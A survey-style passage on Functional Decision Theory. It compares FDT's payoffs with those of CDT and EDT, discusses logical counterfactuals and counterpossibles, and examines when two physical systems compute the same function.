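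The table compares the options in all these cases before and after the agent takes her observations into account. In Bomb, death counts as a loss of $10 million. In Blackmail, ruin counts as a loss of $1,000,000, and the blackmailer errs once in ten million cases. In Procreation, a happy life is worth 10, a miserable one 4 and not existing 0, and the man has an 80% chance of not existing if FDT recommends having no children.

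| Problem | FDT's option, before | Alternative, before | FDT's option, after | Alternative, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent boxes: take one, or both | $990,010 | $11,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Bomb: take Left, or Right | almost $0 | −$100 | −$10,000,000 | −$100 |
| Blackmail: refuse, or pay | −$0.10 | −$1 | −$1,000,000 | −$1 |
| Procreation: children, or none | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |

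In every row, FDT's option is better before and worse after.

### Do FDT agents earn more?

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly on the grounds that agents who follow it end up with more of what they want. They claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in fair problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. It could do worse in an unfair problem, such as one where a mind reader gives $1,000,000 to everyone who follows EDT. They argue that Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever her reasons.

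Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that their definition of a fair problem isn't precise. Suppose somebody has a copy of an FDT agent and fines anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always pays the fine, while agents who follow other theories may escape it. The problem seems to fit the definition, because the fine depends only on how people act. Yet they consider it unfair to FDT, and would compare the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent who is fined for acting as a copy of herself does. But they have no general way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem for another.

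Schwarz also points out that theorists can interpret "depends" differently. A causal theorist can deny that Newcomb's problem is fair, because the payoff also depends on what is already in the box, which the agent can't affect. An evidential theorist can say that an outcome depends on an act whenever the act is evidence for it, and by that standard EDT often does better than FDT. The comparison favours FDT if we use FDT's own notion of dependence to decide which problems are fair.

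Which agents do better also depends on whose earnings we compare. FDT agents leave the transparent boxes much richer if we follow everyone from before the prediction, but among people who see a full box, those who take both leave with $1,000 more. Schwarz accepts that it can make sense to count how an agent's dispositions affect the situations she meets, as an engineer designing an agent would. But the best design then depends on the environment, and in a world where followers of FDT were punished, the engineer would choose something else. MacAskill adds that CDT and EDT are standards for judging acts, so comparing designs doesn't test them.

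Demski denies that the charge of choosing a favorable test applies equally to all the theories. By their own standards, CDT and EDT would often recommend switching to FDT for future problems, whereas FDT recommends keeping FDT. This is the best version of the argument from results, because it doesn't begin by assuming FDT's standard. But it doesn't show that a causal theorist who faces a full box now should leave the $1,000, because, as Yudkowsky and Soares themselves note, CDT recommends switching only for future problems and still following CDT in any already under way.

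### The dispute in 2026

The argument resumed in June 2026. According to *Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026), FDT extends CDT to cases of logical dependence, such as twins and perfect predictors, which CDT arguably gets wrong. Meanwhile, a critic revived MacAskill's and Schwarz's objections and joked that at most one academic decision theorist accepts FDT.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a reply published in early July by someone who claims to be just barely a published academic decision theorist, concedes that FDT's definitions have problems and sketches a "pragmatic" version meant to avoid them. It also argues that decision theory overlaps with game theory whenever a predictor responds to what an agent would do in circumstances that may never arise. In game theory, it is normal for a threat to be worth making even though carrying it out would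 hurt the person who made it. On this view, burning in Bomb is like having to carry out such a threat.

A few days later, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* attributed the long disagreement to the two camps asking different questions. It quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks much of the dispute is about what words like "right" mean and which questions are interesting. This fits the argument about earnings, where one side evaluates policies and the other evaluates acts. But the two sides also give opposite advice to someone who is looking at the bomb, so the disagreement isn't only about words.

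## What would it mean for a fixed algorithm to return something else?

FDT asks an agent to suppose that her decision function F returns each of her options in turn. Its defenders admit that all but one of these suppositions are mathematically false, like "6288 + 1048 is 7337". Philosophers call a conditional whose "if" part could not be true, such as "if 7 were even, 8 would be odd", a counterpossible. FDT relies on logical counterfactuals, which state what would be true if a given computation had returned a different output. Soares and Levinstein concede that a full specification of FDT needs a nontrivial account of these counterfactuals, and call this the most important of the theory's new problems.

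Schwarz, who reviewed the paper on FDT for a philosophy journal, has three worries about such suppositions. One comes from proofs by contradiction. To prove that there is no largest prime, a mathematician supposes that there is one and derives consequences until two of them conflict. She accepts "if there were a largest prime, this would be so" for anything she can derive. But anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so by this standard, if F returned an option that it doesn't return, the closed box would be empty and would also contain a million. The agent then can't put a value on any option except the one she will take.

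Schwarz also doubts that the agent's probabilities would still obey the laws of probability. The agent has to stay certain of basic arithmetic while she supposes that F returns "two-box", or she couldn't calculate anything. But if F actually returns "one-box", basic arithmetic entails that it doesn't return "two-box". She would then be certain of some statements and also certain that one of their consequences is false. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT can adapt a theorem by James Joyce that derives the expected utility rule from simpler conditions on preference, but the theorem assumes that an agent's probabilities remain coherent when she supposes something.

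The remaining worry is what else changes when an agent supposes that a function returns something different. Ordinary suppositions concern an event at a particular time and place, but a function's output has no location. Suppose F returns "refuse" on receiving a blackmailer's letter and "one-box" in Newcomb's problem. If the agent supposes that F returns "pay" on receiving the letter, it is unclear whether F still returns "one-box" in Newcomb's problem. If it doesn't, FDT might recommend paying the blackmailer because of what the agent would win in an unrelated Newcomb problem.

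The worry about coherence has the best answer. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, distinguishes the agent's use of "and" and "not" from the theorist's. Suppose a theorist represents the agent's uncertainty as a list of scenarios, in one of which F both returns and doesn't return "two-box". The agent can give that scenario a probability of 0.2, and the probabilities of all the scenarios can still add up to 1. The agent's "not" behaves strangely inside the scenario, but the theorist uses the word in the normal way, and the laws of probability apply to the theorist's list. The distinction doesn't settle which scenarios belong on the list or how probable each should be.

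### Are all counterpossibles true?

On the standard account, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed, "if A had been so, B would have been so" is true if B holds in all the possible worlds most like ours in which A holds. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so the statement, called a counterpossible, is true whatever B is. A fixed algorithm F that returns "one-box" cannot return "two-box", so on this account it is true that the closed box would be empty if F returned "two-box", and also true that it would be full.

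In *Counterpossibles*, Timothy Williamson defends this account against examples that seem to refute it. One involves Thomas Hobbes, who believed he had found a way to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, which is impossible with ruler and compass. It seems obvious that if Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared, and so it seems false that they would have cared. Williamson thinks both statements are true. In his view, people rely on a rule of thumb: once they accept that something would have happened, they reject the claim that it wouldn't have. The rule works whenever the "if" part is possible, so they seldom notice that it fails when that part is impossible. Similarly, many people would call "every dolphin in Oxford has arms and legs" false, although it is true if Oxford has no dolphins.

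He also argues that mathematics needs conflicting counterpossibles. If there were a largest prime p, the number p! + 1 (one more than the product of the whole numbers from 1 to p) would be prime, because no prime up to p divides it. It would also be composite, because it is larger than p. The proof that there is no largest prime uses both statements, and a theory that counted either as false would make the proof harder to state.

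Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, finds evidence for the opposite view in mathematics too. No program can solve the halting problem, and none can solve the validity problem, which is to determine whether any given sentence of formal logic is true under every interpretation. Yet mathematicians accept the first of these statements and reject the second:

- If an algorithm could solve the validity problem, an algorithm could solve the halting problem.
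- If an algorithm could solve the validity problem, an algorithm could determine which sentences of arithmetic are true.

Jenny argues that both are counterpossibles, because an algorithm is an abstract object that either exists necessarily or couldn't exist. Comparisons like these are the subject of relative computability. Martin Davis introduces the field in his 1958 textbook by asking what else we could solve if we could solve a given problem. If every counterpossible were true, every unsolvable problem would reduce to every other, and the only question left to study in the field would be which problems are solvable.

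A defender of the standard account can answer that mathematicians are really talking about oracles, devices that supply correct answers without calculating them. Such a device may be possible even though the algorithm isn't. Jenny accepts that this translation gives the right results, but argues that it isn't how people come to understand the subject. In his textbook, for example, Hartley Rogers rejects one formal definition of "reducible" because it doesn't fit an intuitive notion he has explained with a counterfactual.

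Other translations give wrong results. Suppose a machine takes a minute to complete its first step, and each later step takes half as long as the one before, so that it completes infinitely many steps in two minutes. It could solve any problem whose "yes" cases an ordinary program can list one by one. Those problems include pairs in which neither reduces to the other, so facts about such machines can't be what the mathematicians mean. The translation into oracles is still a good reply to Jenny, because mathematicians could adopt it without losing any theorems.

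Scientists outside mathematics also seem to treat some counterpossibles as false. According to *Counterpossibles in science: an experimental study*, 86 biologists read two conditionals, based on a well-known biological model, whose "if" parts many philosophers would call impossible. They consistently judged one true and the other false. Williamson could explain these judgments by the same rule of thumb as in the Hobbes case.

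Even if Jenny is right, FDT needs more than for some counterpossibles to be false. Jenny's theory works because mathematicians had already ranked unsolvable problems by difficulty. The halting and validity problems are equally hard, and arithmetical truth is much harder, so the smallest change that makes the validity problem solvable leaves arithmetical truth unsolvable. Nobody has a similar ranking for suppositions about what one particular program returns. Kocurek lists several general accounts, including some that add impossible worlds to the standard theory and some that add mathematical facts to causal graphs. But he acknowledges that, while experiments can reveal causes, there is no established way to discover which mathematical facts depend on which. He suggests that artificial agents might learn which graphs lead to good results in typical problems.

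### Supposing that one is a different kind of agent

It may be better to avoid the impossible supposition that a fixed algorithm returns something else. Schwarz asks why the agent doesn't instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a given act. That is an ordinary possibility, since some possible agents do choose it.

Kocurek develops the suggestion by noting an ambiguity. "If the mayor were a socialist" can be about the current mayor or about somebody else holding the office. Similarly, "if my algorithm returned two-box" can be about the function the agent actually computes or about whichever function she would have computed. Only the first reading is impossible. On the second, she imagines having a different algorithm, which the predictor would have modelled instead, so the closed box would probably have been empty. Kocurek thinks the second reading is enough to give FDT's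 answers in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and the standard version of Death in Damascus. An agent needs the impossible reading only if she is certain which function she computes and remains certain whatever she supposes. Hardly any people are in that position, but a program with access to its own source code might be.

This substitute can change what FDT recommends. In Procreation, FDT recommends that a man have children, which makes him miserable, because his father followed the same theory. If he supposes only that he is the kind of person who stays childless, his father's choice doesn't change, and he can stay childless and be happy. That seems an improvement. But in the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, the agent wants the other player's choice to change along with hers. If she had been a different kind of agent, the other player might no longer have been her copy. She has to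 add that whatever made her different would have made the copy different too, and the substitute includes no rule for when she may add this.

### Conditioning on the output

While an agent is logically uncertain about what F returns, she can assign a probability to "F returns two-box" and work out how good things would be given that it is true. For all she knows, it could be true.

The method fails once she is certain of the output, for the same reason EDT fails in the 5-and-10 problem when the agent is certain of its act. Adding a little uncertainty may not help. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) imagine an agent following EDT that is almost sure to take a bad option and would take the best one only if cosmic rays struck it. Given that it takes the best option, the agent has been damaged and would pay a lot to be reset, so the best option looks bad. Conditioning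 on what the algorithm returns avoids this problem, because damage to a machine doesn't alter the mathematical function it was built to compute. But an output can still be evidence of other things that it doesn't bring about.

In June 2026 a critic of FDT used a gene to show this. Suppose that half of all people have a gene that inclines them to two-box. Of those with the gene, 90% two-box, and of those without it, 90% one-box. The predictor tests for the gene and fills the closed box if he doesn't find it. He doesn't model anybody's reasoning, so FDT is supposed to recommend two-boxing. But if the agent learned that her algorithm returns "one-box", she would become 90% confident that she lacks the gene and that the box is full. With these illustrative figures, the two ways of calculating give opposite advice:

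| | Conditioning on the output | Setting the output and leaving the gene alone |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $900,000 | $500,000 |
| Two-box | $101,000 | $501,000 |

Conditioning therefore gives the same answer as EDT. By the same reasoning, it can recommend against smoking in the smoking lesion problem, which defenders of FDT use to argue against EDT. One repair is to count only what an output indicates about other algorithms, which excludes the gene because a gene isn't an algorithm. The critic replies by adding an algorithm to the example. If a computer program tests for the gene and fills the box based on the result, the agent's output is evidence about the program's output, and she one-boxes again.

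The objection assumes that the agent doesn't know which function she computes, or on what input. If everyone in the statistics computed the same function on the same input, they would all choose alike, and the gene couldn't be correlated with their choices. The gene must give people different functions or different inputs, such as a stronger desire for the extra $1,000. An agent who knew her function and input would learn nothing about her genes from the output. This reply is sound, but defenders of EDT say much the same about the smoking lesion, so it doesn't distinguish between the two theories.

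The critic concludes that conditioning turns FDT into an updateless form of EDT. Unlike ordinary EDT, this theory recommends refusing to pay in XOR Blackmail, because before any letter arrives, what F would return on receiving one is no evidence of termites. Someone who wanted FDT mainly for that kind of case, or for cooperating with near-copies, might accept the result, but someone who wanted it to recommend smoking can't. Kocurek's version handles smoking better because its recommendation depends on what would have happened if the agent had had a different algorithm, in which case her genes would presumably have been the same, and not on what she would learn from the output.

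### Taylor's two alternatives

Jessica Taylor's *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* starts with a robot that learns its source code is A and then does X, although it felt able to do Y. Later it runs A on the same observations and finds that A returns X. If it still believes it could have done Y, it seems to believe in a world where A returns Y, which is contradictory.

Under one alternative, counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had done Y. Before it acts, the robot doesn't know what it will do, so it can ask which results are certain to follow if it does X and which if it does Y, then pick the act with the best guaranteed result. Once it knows that A returns X, every statement of the form "if I do Y, this follows" is trivially true, so it can no longer compare the two acts. Y was open only in the sense that the robot didn't yet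 know it would do X. Taylor sees two problems with this view. A spurious proof can mislead the robot if it becomes sure of its act too early, and an observer who can already calculate what A returns can't use the robot's conditionals to judge whether it chose well.

Taylor came to prefer the other alternative, policy-dependent source code. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every observation the agent might make, and the same code can't produce two different policies. If the robot had been disposed to do Y on seeing code A, it would have had some other code, B, and wouldn't have seen A. This imagined world contains no contradiction, but what the robot sees now depends on what it would go on to do. So does the past, since its programmers must have written B. A proof that A returns X also can't make the robot dismiss Y, because in the world where it does Y, its code isn't A.

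A commenter doubts that imagined worlds where the algorithm returns something else are a good guide to action. Suppose a robot has faced the same choice many times, and going left has always paid 10 and going right 5. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine having been programmed to go right despite everything it has learned. The most plausible world containing such a robot may be very unlike ours, and going right might pay 100 there. The robot would then go right for a reward that exists only in the imagined world.

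Taylor answers that logical counterfactuals are even stranger, because the robot has to imagine that a program built to maximise its reward goes right when left is obviously better. Taylor finds it easier to imagine that the program was built to do something else. This is a fair point about which world is easier to describe, but it gives the robot no reason to trust the 100. Taylor also grants that the proposal resembles EDT, since it treats the kind of agent one is as a consequence of one's policy, and that it raises the same questions as the smoking lesion.

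The 2026 reply *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* leaves out logical counterfactuals and relies on a practical standard for when two algorithms are equivalent.

### Does CDT have the same trouble?

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same charge of impossibility against CDT, which they say requires an agent to imagine her act changing while her decision function stays the same. Schwarz disagrees, because a causal theorist who considers what would happen if she took one box also imagines her decision function returning "one-box", which is possible if she might have had a different function. He adds that the detailed versions of CDT by Lewis, Joyce and Skyrms don't appeal to impossible propositions.

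In a deterministic world, however, CDT faces a similar difficulty. The agent's act doesn't affect the distant past or the laws of nature, so a causal theorist wants to keep both fixed while comparing options. But the past and the laws together entail a single act, so, as *Decision-making under determinism* points out, she can't hold both fixed and vary the choice. The consequence argument against free will rests on the same facts.

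Lewis's solution was to allow a small violation of the laws of nature. On his account, if Richard Nixon had pressed a certain button, the past would have been the same until shortly beforehand, when a small miracle, such as the firing of one extra neuron in his brain, would have led him to press it. This event would violate our laws but not those of the imagined world, which contains no contradiction. CDT's supposition therefore breaks a law of physics, while FDT's breaks a law of arithmetic.

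Arif Ahmed devised cases in which even a small miracle makes CDT recommend the wrong bet. *Causal Decision Theory is false* describes one in which Suzie is certain of determinism and must take one of two bets on a proposition P. P is true if the state of the world in the distant past, together with the actual laws, determines that she takes Bet 2.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
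| Bet 2 | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

If Suzie takes Bet 2, the past and the laws determined that she would, so P is true and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. But P's truth depends on the distant past and our actual laws, and a small miracle today changes neither. CDT therefore treats P as independent of her choice. Bet 1 pays $9 more than Bet 2 whether P is true or false, so CDT recommends Bet 1, which she is certain to lose.

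Bets on the laws raise another problem. Suppose someone asks Suzie whether a deterministic theory, such as Newtonian physics, is true, and all she wants is to answer correctly. If she is confident of the theory, she should say yes. But on Lewis's account, if the theory is true and she will say yes, then had she said no, a miracle would have made the theory false and "no" correct. If the theory is true and she will say no, her answer is wrong, but "yes" would have been wrong too, because a miracle would again have made the theory false. So "yes" never does better than "no" when the theory is true, and it does worse when the theory is false. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021) observes that under CDT she should therefore deny Newtonian physics, however confident of it she is.

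### Elga's proof and the replies

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, considers any theory that values an act by its expected outcome on the supposition that the agent does it, and proves that no small adjustment will handle both kinds of case. Suppose an agent is more than 50% confident of a deterministic theory D. In one problem, she raises her hand to affirm D or keeps it down to deny it, and cares only about being right. In the other, she wins a small bonus if she keeps her hand down and a large prize if H is true, where H is the proposition that D and the condition of the world at the start of 1900 together entail that she raises her hand. The second problem is like Newcomb's, with H in place of the full box, so a causal theorist should keep her hand down.

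1. To affirm D in the first problem, the agent must find D more probable, supposing she raises her hand, than the falsity of D, supposing she doesn't.
2. If D is true and she raises her hand, H is true. So supposing she raises it, H is at least as probable as D.
3. If D is true and she doesn't raise her hand, H is false. So supposing she doesn't, H is at most as probable as the falsity of D.
4. H is therefore more probable on the supposition that she raises her hand. If the prize is large enough, the theory tells her to raise it in the second problem.

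So a causal theorist has to give up either one of the two verdicts or this way of valuing acts. Elga describes attempts of each kind. Some theorists deny that such cases are genuine decisions. Others leave impossible combinations of act and circumstance out of the calculation. For Suzie, this removes the $10 win and the $10 loss, leaving a choice between a sure loss of $1 and a sure win of $1. She then makes the right bet, but the theorist has to ignore the dominance argument in some cases while relying on it to justify two-boxing in the ordinary Newcomb's problem.

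Dorr (2016) holds in *Against Counterfactual Miracles* that if somebody in a deterministic world had acted otherwise, the laws would still have held and the distant past would have been slightly different. *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* notes that a version of CDT based on these counterfactuals gives Ahmed's preferred answers. Ahmed objects to basing CDT on a dependence that isn't causal. In this version, the past depends on the agent's act, although she doesn't cause it. Defenders of FDT say something similar about predictions.

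Other replies try to keep both the past and the laws. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, offers a theory on which no law would have been broken and the universe would have begun in the same way. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* suggests either adding impossible worlds to the standard account or describing the bets in terms that always refer to the actual laws. Causal theorists who accept impossible worlds can hardly object to FDT just for using them.

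Still, causal decision theory needs them less often than FDT does. Ahmed's cases depend on unusual bets about the distant past or the laws. When Suzie decides whether to take an umbrella, causal decision theory can compare her options adequately by supposing a small miracle in her brain. FDT has to say what would follow from a different output of F before it can evaluate even this choice, unless it adopts one of the substitutes.

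## When do two systems run the same algorithm?

Under FDT, an agent supposes that her decision function returns a given act wherever anything computes that function. To apply this, she has to know which things compute it. An exact copy of her does, and a rock presumably doesn't. A brother who thinks much as she does and a predictor with only a rough idea of her character are harder cases.

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the behaviour of two systems depends on the same function if both compute it, even if their designs differ. They exclude coincidental similarities. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo are both pink, their colours don't depend on each other, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris had been green.

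### Two calculators

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that no fact settles whether two physical systems run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. For 6288 + 1048, the ordinary calculator displays 7336 and the foreign one displays −7336. If the minus sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign. If people there read "−7336" as a positive number, it just adds, and the machines differ only in notation.

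MacAskill thinks the choice between these readings is arbitrary. It would be just as arbitrary for a predictor's simulation of an agent in Newcomb's problem. FDT recommends one-boxing if we read the simulation's output in a way that means it ran her algorithm, and two-boxing if we read it in a way that means it didn't.

Ordinary electronics has the same ambiguity. *The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes a two-input gate that outputs a high voltage if both inputs are high and a low voltage otherwise. If high means "true", the output is true only when both inputs are, so the gate computes "and". If low means "true", the output is true when at least one input is, so the same gate computes "or".

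Fresco and colleagues require the labels to be consistent, and some functions stay the same when the labels are swapped. For example, a gate that turns high into low and low into high computes "not" on either reading. Consistency also limits what the foreign calculator can be doing. Suppose its users read every minus sign in reverse, on the keys as well as on the display. When they type 6 × 7, they mean −6 × −7, and they read the displayed −42 as 42, which is correct. But when they type 6 + 7, they mean −6 + −7, and they read the displayed −13 as 13, so on this reading the machine multiplies correctly but adds incorrectly.

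MacAskill's second reading therefore works only if the sign means one thing on the keys and the opposite on the display. A manufacturer could adopt that convention, so his example still works. But fewer readings fit a machine that performs many operations and reuses its results as inputs, as deliberation presumably does.

### Does a rock compute?

Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton that has no inputs or outputs. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) explains the argument using an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B.

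1. Divide seven minutes in the life of a rock into one-minute stages. Outside influences such as radiation keep changing the rock, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice.
2. Let A stand for any state the rock was in during the first, third, fifth or seventh minute, and B for any state it was in during the others.
3. The rock has then gone through the sequence ABABABA, just as the automaton would.

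Searle similarly argued that, under the right interpretation, his wall runs the word processor WordStar. If this is right, an agent who follows FDT would have to suppose that rocks and walls change with her choice. MacAskill worries that if some part of the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm, she would have to imagine a different economy for each of her options, even though the economy is clearly irrelevant to her decision.

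Chalmers replies that an implementation must also make the right transitions in circumstances that didn't occur. If the weather had been slightly different, the rock might not have gone from A to B. If the automaton has other states that it didn't enter this time, the rock also needs states that correspond to them and lead to the right successors.

This requirement is too weak. Chalmers proves that any object with a reliable clock, and a dial that stays where someone sets it, meets the requirement for every automaton without inputs. The requirement is harder to meet for automata with inputs, but it is still too weak. For example, one machine might test whether each input is prime and then output 0 regardless. A much simpler machine that always outputs 0 would count as implementing the first machine if it also had a dial and kept a record of its inputs.

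He therefore divides the state of a computation into parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the object and must change correctly for every combination of states of the other parts. An object could still meet these conditions without really running the computation if every part recorded the whole previous state. But with three parts, the object would triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size.

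This rules out the rock, and it rules out the economy unless the economy shares the detailed structure of the agent's deliberation. It doesn't settle the case of the calculators, because Chalmers accepts that one system can implement several automata at once and leaves open which ways of reading inputs and outputs are legitimate.

Piccinini's *Computation without Representation* (2008) identifies computational states by their function in a mechanism, not by what they represent. On the resulting account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, a computing system is a mechanism whose parts have the function of processing something according to rules that don't depend on what the parts are made of. A rock's parts have no such function, so it computes nothing. The account also allows for mistakes. A calculator that displays 7335 for 6288 +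 1048 has failed to add, whereas on Chalmers's account it has successfully computed some other function. This would help FDT, because a predictor's flawed model of an agent could count as a faulty computation of her decision function.

Piccinini's account doesn't single out one of the two readings of the foreign calculator either. In *Individuation Without Representation*, Dewhurst (2016) says Piccinini accepts that an ambiguous circuit performs several computations at once, and that the context determines which best explains the circuit's behavior.

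Dewhurst holds that physical structure alone determines the computation. On his view, the two calculators perform different computations because they produce different displays from the same keys. He admits this may imply that no two physical systems ever perform the same computation, since they always differ in some way. Fresco and colleagues object that, on this view, an electrical "and" gate and a hydraulic one would not compute the same function. If Dewhurst is right, a brain and a predictor's computer would never compute the same function either, so FDT would recommend two-boxing even against a perfect simulation.

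Appealing to context is more promising. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf argue in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* that when a system's physical structure doesn't determine what it computes, its function in its wider surroundings can. Shagrir, in *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, gives the example of a gate that controls an arm. Describing it as an "or" gate explains when the arm moves in one set-up, but explaining the movement in another set-up requires describing the same gate as an "and" gate. Egan replies in *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the gate receives different voltages in the two set-ups, so they differ physically.

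Newcomb's problem supplies the context that FDT needs. Suppose the predictor's simulation prints its answers in French, and the predictor leaves the closed box empty when it prints "deux boîtes". That output corresponds to two-boxing, whatever the words might mean elsewhere. A commenter on MacAskill's note makes this point, and adds that the simulation also differs from the agent in weight, speed and power consumption, none of which affects what is in the box.

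### Same function, different method

MacAskill asks whether two systems run the same algorithm, but Yudkowsky and Soares require only that the systems compute the same function. FDT therefore doesn't need a rule for when two programs express the same algorithm, and computer scientists have no such rule. Even a predictor who looks up the agent's choices in a complete and accurate table computes the same function as the agent.

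But computing the same function isn't enough, because two systems might do so by chance. Suppose somebody fills in a table of choices by tossing coins, and the table happens to match the agent's function for every input. If the agent supposes that her function returns "two-box", she has no reason to suppose that the coins fell differently. She would have a reason to suppose that the table was different if somebody had made it by studying how she reasons. FDT therefore requires an explanation for the match, not only a match, for the same reason that it ignores the colours of the two pink calculators.

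There is also a limit on how well an agent could recognise her own function in other programs. Henry Rice published a theorem in 1953 about properties of the functions that programs compute. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no general procedure can determine for every program whether it has the property. One such property is computing the same function as a given program, and this case follows from the halting problem:

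1. Take any program P and any input x. Let R be a program that always returns "one-box".
2. Write a program Q that runs P on x, ignores the result, and then returns "one-box".
3. If P stops on x, Q computes the same function as R. If P runs for ever, Q never returns anything.
4. A procedure that could always tell whether Q and R compute the same function would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

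So an agent can't have a routine that finds every program equivalent to her own and never makes a mistake. Equivalence is still determinate, because Q and R either compute the same function or they don't, even if nobody can find out which. The theorem therefore doesn't support MacAskill's argument, which is about which program a physical object runs.

Many particular cases are also easy. Renaming a program's variables obviously leaves its function unchanged, and a short proof shows that mergesort and quicksort both sort. If two programs always produce an output by a deadline and can receive only finitely many inputs, running both on every input shows whether they compute the same function, though this may take far too long. An agent who can't determine whether they do can still assign a probability to it, as she might to a claim about a distant digit of π.

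### Inferring one output from another

In the argument over FDT that resumed in June 2026, one defender replied that the two calculators do run the same algorithm in the sense that matters, because knowing what one displays helps us work out what the other does. We don't ordinarily need this inference, since we could do the sum ourselves, but an agent who is still deliberating doesn't yet know what her own program returns, so such an inference can tell her something new.

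The defender tests this on a prisoner's dilemma between twins. One twin sits in a red room and the other in a blue room. The first runs a program written in the language C. The second runs the same program in an invented language that is just like C except that capital and small letters have changed places. The first twin reasons as follows:

1. Suppose my program returns "cooperate" in my situation. Some series of steps leads to that output.
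2. If I exchange "red" and "blue" throughout those steps, they are still valid steps of the program. So it also returns "cooperate" for someone in a blue room whose twin is in a red one.
3. Translating a program between the two languages never changes what it does. So my twin's program returns "cooperate" too.
4. By the same reasoning, if my program returns "defect", so does my twin's.

She compares a payoff of 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates. She never has to decide whether programs in different languages are "really" the same.

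The test also works when the swap affects the act itself. Suppose the twin runs her program and then does the opposite of what it returns, much as the foreign calculator reverses the sign. She gets 0 if she cooperates, because her twin then defects, and 3 if she defects, because her twin then cooperates. People could argue about whether this twin runs her algorithm, but she should defect either way.

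The rock fails the test because the agent can't learn anything about her choice from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection by Jack Copeland that interpretations like Putnam's are made after the fact, since the interpreter starts with the finished computation and then groups the rock's states to fit it. The agent would therefore have to know how her deliberation ends before she could match the rock to it.

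The inference depends on step 2's assumption that the program treats the two colours alike. If the program contains the line "in a red room, cooperate", swapping the colours produces the steps of a different program, and the twins may act differently. The inference also requires the agent to avoid spurious proofs about the option she doesn't take.

### Agents who are only similar

Yudkowsky and Soares allow for imperfect matches. They say that if a predictor's model has flaws or the agent's behaviour is partly random, the dependence weakens but doesn't disappear.

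This is straightforward if the other player computes the same function as the agent but occasionally fails to act on its output. If the other player does the opposite of what the function returns 10% of the time, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to the agent, and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.

The answer is much less clear if the agent's brother computes a slightly different function. Suppose both siblings use the same procedure to compare the options, but he then applies his own rule about whom to trust. To evaluate defecting, the agent supposes that her function returns "defect". Her brother's choice probably changes too if the shared procedure gave a different result, but it stays the same if the change came from a later step that only she takes. FDT doesn't specify which of these to imagine, and she can't infer it from the code, because her function actually returns only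 one output. She could use statistics about how often siblings agree, but that is EDT's method, and it would bring back EDT's problem with the smoking lesion.

In the discussion of MacAskill's note, Demski suggests treating logical counterfactuals as subjective, as many people treat probabilities. Two agents could then reasonably disagree about how far a brother's choice depends on theirs. He acknowledges that more indeterminacy is still worse than less. He also doubts that causal theorists have an easier task, since a robot that repeatedly plays against an exact simulation of itself might learn that it controls the other player long before it learns that the two run on separate computers. That is a fair point about what is easy to learn, but a causal theorist would say that the robot is wrong to believe it controls the other player.

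### Predictors who run no copy

A predictor may not model the agent's reasoning at all. Besides the predictor who relies on nationality, MacAskill mentions one who relies on past behaviour and another who paints the transparent box the agent's favourite colour, knowing that the agent will struggle to leave it behind.

FDT usually recommends two-boxing when the prediction is based on nationality, but Demski describes a possible exception. Suppose a Scottish agent two-boxes because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. When she considers what would happen if her reasoning led her to one-box, she should perhaps assume that the tale's other readers would one-box too. Suppose also that the predictor fills the box for Scots if most of them one-box. If 45% do so now, the extra 10% would make a majority and fill her box, so she should one-box. If only 30% do, her box would stay empty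 even with the extra 10%, so she should two-box.

Past behaviour is a less obvious case than nationality. If the agent faced the same problem last year and chose by the same function, that choice was an output of the function. A predictor who looks it up has a record of that output, even though he has no copy of her. If she had the same information then as now, FDT should recommend one-boxing. But she now remembers last year's choice, so her input has changed. She again has to judge whether the two cases are similar enough.

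### Does the advice jump?

MacAskill objects that if FDT treats predictors and statistical regularities differently, its advice must change abruptly somewhere between them. He starts with a physical process, like the smoking lesion, that inclines people to one-box and also puts money in the closed box. In this case, FDT recommends two-boxing. He then adds a person who inspects the process and fills the box if the process is going to make the agent one-box. He presumes that FDT now recommends one-boxing, and asks why it should matter that another person puts the money in the box.

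The MIRI employee who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* replies that it shouldn't matter. The process comes before the agent's decision and doesn't depend on it, so FDT still recommends two-boxing. This seems right, since inspecting a lesion, like checking a passport, doesn't model the agent's reasoning.

MacAskill's other series is harder to answer. He makes the process itself gradually more complicated, until it amounts to a predictor who reasons about the agent. At some point, a tiny physical change has to switch FDT's advice from two-boxing to one-boxing.

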